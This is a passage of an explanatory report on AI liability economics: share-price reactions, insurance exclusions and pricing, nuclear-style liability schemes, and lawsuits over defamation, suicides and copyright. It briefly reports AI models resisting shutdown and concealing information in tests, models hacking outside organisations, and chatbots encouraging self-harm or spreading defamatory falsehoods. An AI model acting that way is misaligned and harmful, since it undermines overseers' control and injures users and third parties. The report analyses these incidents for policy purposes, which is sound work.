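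Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded on VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers and investors. If the pattern applies to AI, market governance would also need these larger penalties. Developers would already have a strong reason to avoid harming customers, but their reason to protect everyone else would come mostly from the law.

### Evidence against the pattern

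Flammer (2013) found that share prices reacted more negatively to environmentally harmful behaviour over time, as outside pressure on companies grew. This suggests that investors have come to care more about the environment, but the finding conflicts with the smaller falls that Brady and colleagues found in recent data. It could also occur without any reputational penalty, because investors who expect heavier fines will value a polluter less even if it loses no customers.

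A study of controversies on Twitter avoids that problem because the 665 events it covers had no direct financial cost. The events involved the 100 or so largest American companies, and the data run up to January 2022. Mirova interprets the resulting falls in share prices as evidence that reputation itself affects a company's value. But the falls were small, at 0.32% for controversies about product liability and 0.33% for those about corporate governance, and both kinds mostly concern customers or investors.

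The penalty for harming customers and investors may also be smaller than the older estimates. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits. Armour and colleagues suggest that this sample included less serious cases. If so, the findings would be consistent, and the large estimates would apply only to the worst scandals.

Even a company that fears for its reputation may not protect its victims. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues looked at what companies did after major violations such as oil spills and lost labour lawsuits. The companies did more to improve their image, but usually not in ways that benefited the people they had harmed. They aimed these efforts at consumers, whatever the violation. An AI developer could similarly respond to a cyberattack on outsiders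 by giving its own customers better privacy controls.

### Security incidents at AI companies in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a sound event study of the 2026 security incidents at AI companies, or a sound estimate of how many customers left because of them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the public learned that summer that their models had hacked other organisations, so neither had a public share price that could fall.

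Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but the effect of a single incident on their share prices would be hard to measure. Suppose a developer is worth $3 trillion and its shares typically stray from their expected return by 1.5% over one day and 2.6% over three. An economist could not confidently attribute a three-day fall to the incident unless it exceeded about 5%, or $150 billion. Event studies overcome this problem by averaging many cases, but there have been few comparable AI incidents.

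The method can also miss a penalty that falls on the whole industry. If one developer's accident frightens investors away from all technology companies, the market index falls too, and the calculation attributes part of the damage to ordinary market movements.

Other evidence is suggestive at best. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026 but postponed the listing after its models broke into Hugging Face. If the break-in caused the delay, OpenAI suffered a real setback for harming an outsider. WGCU also reports that technology shares sank after the American elections in November because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. That would fit the pollution studies, in which investors respond to expected legal costs. But investors were also worried that AI companies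 were spending too much and were overvalued. Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion, but that period ended before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so customers could not have been responding to the disclosure.

AI developers' share prices may fall more than those of banks or polluters when they harm outsiders, because the harm may also make the product less valuable to customers. A bank's customers learn little about their own accounts from its failure to stop money laundering, but a business that runs OpenAI's agents on its network learns that it could be at risk when similar agents break into another company. The effect would be weaker for misuse, since a model that helped a stranger make a weapon is no more dangerous to its other customers than it was before.

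Event studies would miss two kinds of harm even if every developer had listed shares. The first is slow harm, such as the gradual loss of clerical jobs, which has no announcement date. Over a year, the shares in the example above would typically move by about 24% for unrelated reasons, which would hide almost any gradual penalty. The second is harm from incidents that a company never discloses, because investors cannot react to them. A large reputational penalty might make developers more careful, but it also gives them a reason not to disclose incidents.

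### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It had warned in its prospectus that, without appropriate safeguards, advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed there that its models had tried to resist shutdown and conceal information in tests, as DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports.

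Investors still bought the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had aimed for. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, according to Hindustan Times. The asset manager BlackRock requested roughly $10 billion in shares and received only about half.

Investors may have believed the warning, but it contained little news, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. Securities law also requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, so a prospectus may include a risk that its buyers already know about.

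The first day's trading cannot show how much the warning lowered the price either, because an event study needs a history of earlier trading and Anthropic had none. Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the company's value was far below the $2 trillion people had originally anticipated. But the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 2.3% that day, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had just resigned in a scandal. Investors who become alarmed about Anthropic's risks can sell their shares but cannot outvote its founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, according to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026).

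### Why a share price cannot reveal the chance of extinction

A longer trading history would not solve the main problem, which is that shares pay nothing to anyone after human extinction. Let p be the chance of extinction and V be what the company would be worth if extinction were impossible. Ignoring everything else, its price today is

P = (1 − p) · V

Anthropic's value of $1.3 trillion is equally consistent with a p of zero and a V of $1.3 trillion, a p of 10% and a V of about $1.44 trillion, or a p of 50% and a V of $2.6 trillion. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity might also be extremely profitable if it stayed under control, so an investor could raise both estimates and still pay the same price.

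When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, one of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). An investor who accepted that estimate would still have little reason to avoid Anthropic's shares. Suppose that, if humanity survives, $100 in shares will on average become $110 in a year and $100 in government bonds will become $104. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected values to $99 and $93.60. The shares are still the better investment because extinction would make the bonds worthless too.

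Betting against the company does not work either. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price falls because everyone has died, the short seller cannot collect. The bet can pay off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to trade, so the price depends partly on what investors expect others to fear.

Share prices can reflect the risk of a disaster that ruins the developer but leaves markets working. Even then, because of the judgment-proof problem, they reflect only the shareholders' part of the loss. A 1% chance of bankruptcy would take about $13 billion off a company worth $1.3 trillion, whether the disaster did $2 trillion of harm or $20 trillion.

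### Interest rates as an alternative

Extinction risk does not affect the choice between shares and bonds, but it should affect the choice between saving and spending. People who doubt they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save for that date, and borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which they first published in 2023. A standard version of the relationship is

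r = ρ + δ + γ · g

r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Expected growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be much richer later would prefer to spend some of that money now.

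If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 1.5% and nobody expects extinction, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. If growth stayed at 1.5% but people saw a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 4.5%. Expecting either a very good or a very bad future with AI should therefore raise interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real rates in 2023 were too low for investors to have expected either one soon. They also found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which supports the growth term in the formula.

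The method cannot distinguish between the two futures. In this example, a rate of 4.5% could mean a 2% yearly chance of extinction, or growth of 3.5% and no danger at all. Rates can also rise because companies borrow heavily. Anthropic alone has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centres, Hindustan Times reports. Low rates are somewhat more informative, but they show only what investors believe, and investors may be wrong. Someone sure that investors are wrong about extinction can borrow and spend the money now, but few people can borrow enough on that basis to move the bond market.

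Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), an event study of American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the formula above, that would mean investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, including extinction, were less likely. However, the sample contains few releases, and much other news also moves bond yields over several weeks.

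Interest rates would be a poor way to discipline developers even if the rates reflected extinction risk perfectly. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for careful and careless companies alike, so no developer could lower its own borrowing costs much by making its models safer.

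## What insurers will cover

Insurance could reward careful developers in a way that interest rates cannot, because an insurer prices each client separately and can refuse to cover one. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate how often the client's AI will fail and how much each failure will cost. In 2026 many insurers sought the option to exclude AI from their policies, and those that sold AI-specific cover were willing to risk only small sums.

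### How insurers build a premium

A premium has to pay for the claims the insurer expects, its running costs and profit (the loading), and the capital it holds for bad years:

premium = expected loss + loading + r · K

K is the capital held for each client, and r is the yearly return investors want for putting that capital at risk.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss from AI. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will get more than 19 less than once every 200 years on average. It can prepare for 19 claims by holding $90 million beyond the $100 million it expects to pay. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that hits every one of them. The expected loss is the same, but a year in which the flaw occurs costs $10 billion. The table assumes a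 loading of $30,000 and a return of 10%.

| Per client | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loading | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Capital held | $90,000 | $9.9 million |
| Yearly return on that capital | $9,000 | $990,000 |
| Premium | $139,000 | $1,120,000 |

Few businesses would pay $1.12 million a year for a policy that pays out $100,000 a year on average. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but cannot price the risk of a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Five thousand claims of $10 million each would come to $50 billion. Such a fault could spread widely because three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments,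 according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

The example also assumes the insurer knows the chance of failure is 1%. Insurers usually estimate such figures from past claims. But Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents can now handle tasks 64 times as long as they could two years ago, so insurers can learn little about new systems from old claims.

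Cristian Trout, the report's lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) calls the complaint about missing data a distraction, because every new risk starts without any. Insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant, and they already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. This is a good answer for common errors, but testing is much less informative about a flaw that might appear once in a hundred years and affect everyone.

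Insurance can also make clients less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a $1 million safety test would cut a company's expected losses from $5 million to $2 million. An uninsured company would pay for the test, but a fully insured one would skip it unless the insurer could verify the test and would lower the premium by more than $1 million in return.

Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest clients are the most eager to buy. If half of an insurer's clients have expected losses of $50,000 and half have $150,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $100,000. Some low-risk clients will leave because the price is twice their expected loss. The insurer then loses money on the clients who remain and has to raise its price again.

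Both problems arise because insurers lack information about their clients. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers this the most basic obstacle. Insurers do not know which models their clients run, what they use them for or whether their claimed safeguards exist. CSIS cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment, which found that generative AI failed three of the industry's standard tests of insurability outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses and the information gap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces these tests to Berliner's 1982 work. Another test is whether losses happen at random, which is doubtful when a criminal chooses to misuse a model.

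### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most businesses that use AI probably have some insurance for it, although their insurers never priced the risk. An ordinary liability policy that does not mention AI may still pay when an AI system injures someone. Insurers call this silent cover, and Aon says it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Clients cannot be sure of this cover because, as the National Law Review notes, an insurer might dispute whether harm caused by an AI system counts as an accident under the policy.

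Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions in July 2025 that let insurers end silent cover for generative AI. The exclusions took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Verisk's description of three of them.

| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
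| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions are also broad because they apply to claims "arising out of" generative AI. A builder whose only use of AI on a job was to get one cost estimate from a chatbot might lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it.

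That example comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that counted the exclusions in state records. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage found 4,078 records up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by the law firm Hunton, gives 2,369 as the number filed, but in the original count that is the number in force.

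Neither number measures how many businesses have lost cover. The records are state-level, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can appear 40 times, and it doesn't have to add the form to every policy. AIG told reporters that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were using them. Hunton describes their rollout so far as limited.

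Still, insurers want the option to exclude AI. CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to do so. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use or development of AI. Clients can push back, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that it would recommend that clients seek coverage elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

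A small market for explicit AI cover is growing. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, and its HSB division began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June. Start-ups such as Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company specialise in AI risks. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client.

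These policies have gaps too. Hunton found that some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the client cannot explain. Since developers cannot fully explain their own models, a policy with such an exclusion could cover very little if read strictly. Trades Coverage found no standalone replacement for contractors from insurers that file their policies with state regulators.

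CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, but says it is regulating "by withdrawal". A blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless clients alike, so a business cannot get its cover back by using AI more safely. It may use AI less or keep using it without cover. If it keeps using AI as before, the exclusion has prevented no harm, and a victim of a small firm's mistake is less likely to receive full compensation.

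### Cover for developers

Developers need much larger policies than most of their customers do. By October 2025 OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to sources cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits itself. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said a year later that the largest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in saying there is too little of it, but the published limits support his claim.

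According to the National Law Review, Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence than the coverage limits insurers offer.

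For now, a developer's own money matters far more than its insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, gives prospectus figures showing that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The company also received about $79 billion of the $81 billion from November's share sale, and existing shareholders received the rest, according to figures from Anthropic (2026). A $50 million policy would add less than 0.04% to the June total. Possible losses vary widely. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its cash, and the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion, roughly 12 times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

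Developers may also buy small policies to reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined their models. Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it. But a low policy limit caps an insurer's losses, much as bankruptcy caps those of a judgment-proof company, so an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little reason to look for trillion-dollar dangers. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the insurer's expected loss from it is $50,000, and an investigation that cost more than that would cost more than it could be expected to save.

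### Whether insurers make their clients safer

In 2012 the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often act like regulators. They set standards, monitor clients and charge more for dangerous behaviour, because they save money when accidents are rarer. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases where insurers had regulated badly. Some had cut prices to win customers without regard to risk, and others had encouraged clients to comply only superficially or to hide information that might help someone sue them.

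Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to explain why both sides can find examples. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard it creates. That is most likely if companies were taking too little care to begin with. Customers already punish companies for products that hurt them, so Trout sees more room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. He proposes these conditions for frontier AI:

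- Developers face strict liability, so that insurers concentrate on preventing harm and not on winning the argument over who was at fault.
- Developers have to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude.
- One specialised insurer covers all the major developers, and they preferably own it together as a mutual.
- No developer may meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

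A single insurer would capture more of the benefit of safety research. Trout compares it with a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their safety, whereas the insurer saves money on every house. Competing insurers would share the benefit of their research with rivals and might undercut one another by relaxing their standards.

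A compulsory policy from a single insurer would also change who decides on deployment. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off most tankers carrying Iranian oil from marine liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so Iran's exports plummeted, according to CSIS. An insurer's refusal stops an activity only if someone else requires insurance for it. If developers had to insure a model before deploying it and only one insurer could cover them, that insurer would have much the same power as a licensing agency. It would also be a mutual owned by the established companies, which might want to keep newcomers out. Trout answers that no single member would control the board, and that competition law would forbid the mutual from excluding developers arbitrarily.

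Cybersecurity is the closest test of whether ordinary insurers would do any of this without compulsion. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied that market, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. CSIS reports that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security, so insurers could price the risk but not control it. Yet CSIS also says that insurers' requirements determined companies' security practices at a time when federal law covered only a few sectors. Insurers may have changed which precautions companies bought or claimed to have without knowing how well those precautions worked.

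Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second form of identification at login. He also notes that cyber insurance is profitable. But an insurer can make a profit by charging more, even if its clients are hacked just as often.

Trout concedes that cyber insurance has sometimes made institutions less able to learn from their mistakes. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer may stop investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. Something similar could happen with AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested in 2026 that an insurer could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors if staff had reported a safety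 problem internally. Directors might then act on warnings sooner or prefer not to receive them in writing. Trout proposes requiring disclosure by law.

Trout offers workers' compensation as a better precedent. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But machinery was also changing in that period, which may explain some of the decline, and workplace injuries were common enough for insurers to see which precautions worked. For rare catastrophes, Trout relies most on the example of nuclear power.

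### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act, which caps nuclear operators' liability, divides the cost of an accident into layers. Each operator must buy private insurance for the first layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million. The second layer is about $13 billion, though this changes with inflation and the number of reactors, and operators pay into it only after an accident whose cost exceeds the first layer. The government bears any losses above both layers, or the victims do if Congress does not compensate them.

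Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $5 billion of damage. The reactor's insurer pays $500 million, and the operators of all the reactors share the other $4.5 billion. If that is split equally across 90 reactors, operators owe $50 million for each reactor they run. Every operator therefore has a reason to worry about the least careful one.

The law also places strict liability on the operator alone, so victims do not have to work out whether a valve maker or a builder was at fault. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends adapting this combination of exclusive liability and compulsory insurance for AI. This would leave less to litigate, but a business that used a model recklessly could escape liability if only the developer had to pay.

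American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, model risks, rate nuclear plants for safety and inspect them. Trout credits them with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. He also reports that in the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate works out to one incident every four years, and the government's to one every 200 years.

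This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare danger from little data when they know they are covering it. It is weaker evidence that insurance can replace a regulator, because the plants also needed government licences and inspections, and nobody can separate the effects of insurance from those of regulation. Trout does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation.

Critics often call the act's cap a subsidy. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry, so operators pay no premium for damage above it. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, about $86.5 billion would exceed the two layers of coverage. If each reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected damage above the cap would be about $8.7 million per reactor per year. At one in a million, it would be $86,500. The size of the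 subsidy therefore depends on a probability that experts dispute.

A liability cap takes nothing from victims if the company could not have paid more anyway. The nuclear industry's shared fund of $13.5 billion can pay victims more than an operator with $5 billion in assets could. But a frontier AI developer with a market value of $1.3 trillion could pay far more than $13.5 billion. Copying the nuclear amounts would excuse it from paying for harm it could afford to cover, and would weaken its reason to prevent the worst accidents, as Weil objected.

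### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments have also stepped in when private insurers withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers paid $32.5 billion and then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without it, and the US government began to share the risk. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered public backstop now for AI losses that hit many companies at once.

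The objection to state-backed schemes is that owners keep the profits while the public bears the losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that this could encourage risk-taking and even a race to the bottom in regulation. It finds that few scholars favour schemes funded entirely by the state, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. Supporters reply that the public already carries the risk, since no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. A formal scheme at least lets the government charge companies in advance.

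*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a way to set that charge. The government would insure developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer training a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion, and halving the risk would save the developer $500 million. Nuclear operators, by contrast, paid the government fees based on their plants' maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run a plant more carefully.

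A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

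score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If experts predict that 15% of them will choose "above 1%" and 30% do, everyone who chose it gets a score of log 2, or about 0.69, which the organisers then convert into money. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually take that belief as a sign that others have seen the same evidence, and so expect the answer to be more common than the group predicts. Telling the truth then gives the best expected score, provided most other experts are honest too.

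Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, making most respondents independent experts, and fining collusion. A developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models, so the independent experts would have to outweigh errors in both directions. The method also rewards honest answers whether or not they are accurate, so if experts sincerely disagree by a factor of a thousand, the fee could still be far too high or too low. If the fee depended mainly on computing power, it would have the weakness that Weil saw in a tax on model size.

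Trout would spend the fees on public-interest AI programmes, including safety research, partly through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Under the scheme's standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Four developers giving $1 million each would produce $16 million, $12 million of it from the government, while one developer giving $4 million would receive no match. The money would help pay for the shared safety research that companies have little reason to fund under liability alone.

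Money spent on research would not be available to compensate victims, however, so future taxpayers would pay for a disaster unless the government also built up a reserve. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, and he also describes the fee as a tax on the risk. The fee would make dangerous training more expensive but would not give anyone the power to forbid it, so a developer that could afford the fee could train a model that most of the surveyed experts considered dangerous.

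## Lawsuits over AI and harms spread over many people

Insurers lack the past claims they need to price AI risk, and lawsuits are beginning to supply them. The clearest figure so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors whose books it pirated. Families who blame chatbots for suicides have settled on undisclosed terms or are still waiting for a trial. Courts have hardly dealt with harms that are small for each person but spread over millions of people.

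### False statements about named people

In late 2024 Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that an unusual number of customers were cancelling their contracts. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such case existed, according to Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* The false claim came from Google's AI model, Gemini, whose answers appeared above the ordinary search results. Wolf River sued Google for defamation and is seeking more than $110 million. Neither side appears to have announced a judgment or settlement by December 2026.

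The claim is workable because the false statement named the company, its managers could see it, and customers gave it as their reason for cancelling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in these cases usually claim the AI composed the accusation itself, which leaves no earlier web page to blame. In a similar suit, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of embezzlement charges against him. The court dismissed the case in 2025, partly because nobody had believed the falsehood, since the journalist distrusted the answer and quickly found that it was wrong.

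Other plaintiffs have got further. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's suit against Google proceed in September 2026. Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries said he was serving a life sentence for murder, and that they kept making false claims long after he complained. Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that a Munich court found the same feature had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the ruling. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is seeking at least $1.5 million over a summary that called him a sex offender and led to a cancelled concert, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. Plaintiffs choose how much to ask for, so that figure is a poor guide to what a court would award.

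### Deaths linked to chatbots

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Google had rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four others, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms are not public, so other courts and insurers cannot use them to put a price on similar harms.

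Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion three years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that when the company filed, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff. In December it announced it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and license technology to Disney for $20 million, subject to a judge's approval, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

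Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The cash from the two sales is about a quarter of that amount and has to cover everyone with a claim on the company. Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, who can leave before any victim collects, whereas economists' models of the judgment-proof problem treat a company's assets as fixed. The judge let the sale process continue over the objections of 41 states. He did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so they may still face some claims. The families also sued Google, which could pay.

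OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits before one judge in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If it wins that point, the families can't rely on strict product liability and have to prove negligence. In the best-known case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had misused the chatbot, had broken its terms of service and had experienced suicidal thoughts since he was 11, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

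Stored conversations make these claims possible because they can prove what someone read and when, but a jury still has to decide what that person would have done without the chatbot's advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. She died two days after her last dose, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

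Some of the victims were not using ChatGPT themselves. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the son's case could continue alongside the mother's because encouraging self-harm and encouraging harm to others are separate questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University has also sued, and so has a man who claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against the wife for lack of evidence. These cases will test what a developer owes to third parties whom a user attacks, which matters more for catastrophic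 misuse than any claim by a customer.

Lawsuits have already affected what companies deploy. Character.AI stopped offering back-and-forth chats to under-18s in late 2025. OpenAI barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors after the Raines sued, though Thubron notes that it relaxed other mental health restrictions a month later. Both companies were also under pressure from the press and California's legislators, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason for these changes.

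### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's settlement, which covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books.

The authors did not have to prove how much they had lost, because US copyright law provides statutory damages, sums set by law for each violation. The minimum is normally $750 per work, and *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement* (Hamit, 2026) gives the maximum for wilful infringement as $150,000. For 482,000 books, the range is about $360 million to $72 billion. If the authors had instead recovered one lost $20 sale per book, Anthropic would have owed less than $10 million.

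The case also suited a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Anthropic had treated every book in much the same way, and it was possible to list the books and find their owners.

The settlement pays compensation for piracy but not for AI training. The court had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. A novelist who loses readers to AI-written books therefore gets nothing for that loss. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

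### Three dollars each

Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that makes bank fraud easier. Banks reimburse the victims and recover the cost by charging 100 million customers $3 more each. The total loss is $300 million, but no customer will sue for $3, because filing a claim would cost more. Even if the developer could have prevented the loss for $50 million, it would have had no financial reason to do so.

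Even a customer who did sue would probably lose. These are the main obstacles in American law:

- **Proof of cause.** Suppose criminals defrauded 1,000 people a month before the release and 1,400 afterwards, and the model explains the whole increase. Each victim has only a 29% chance of being one of the extra 400. Under the more-likely-than-not test, all 1,400 claims would fail.
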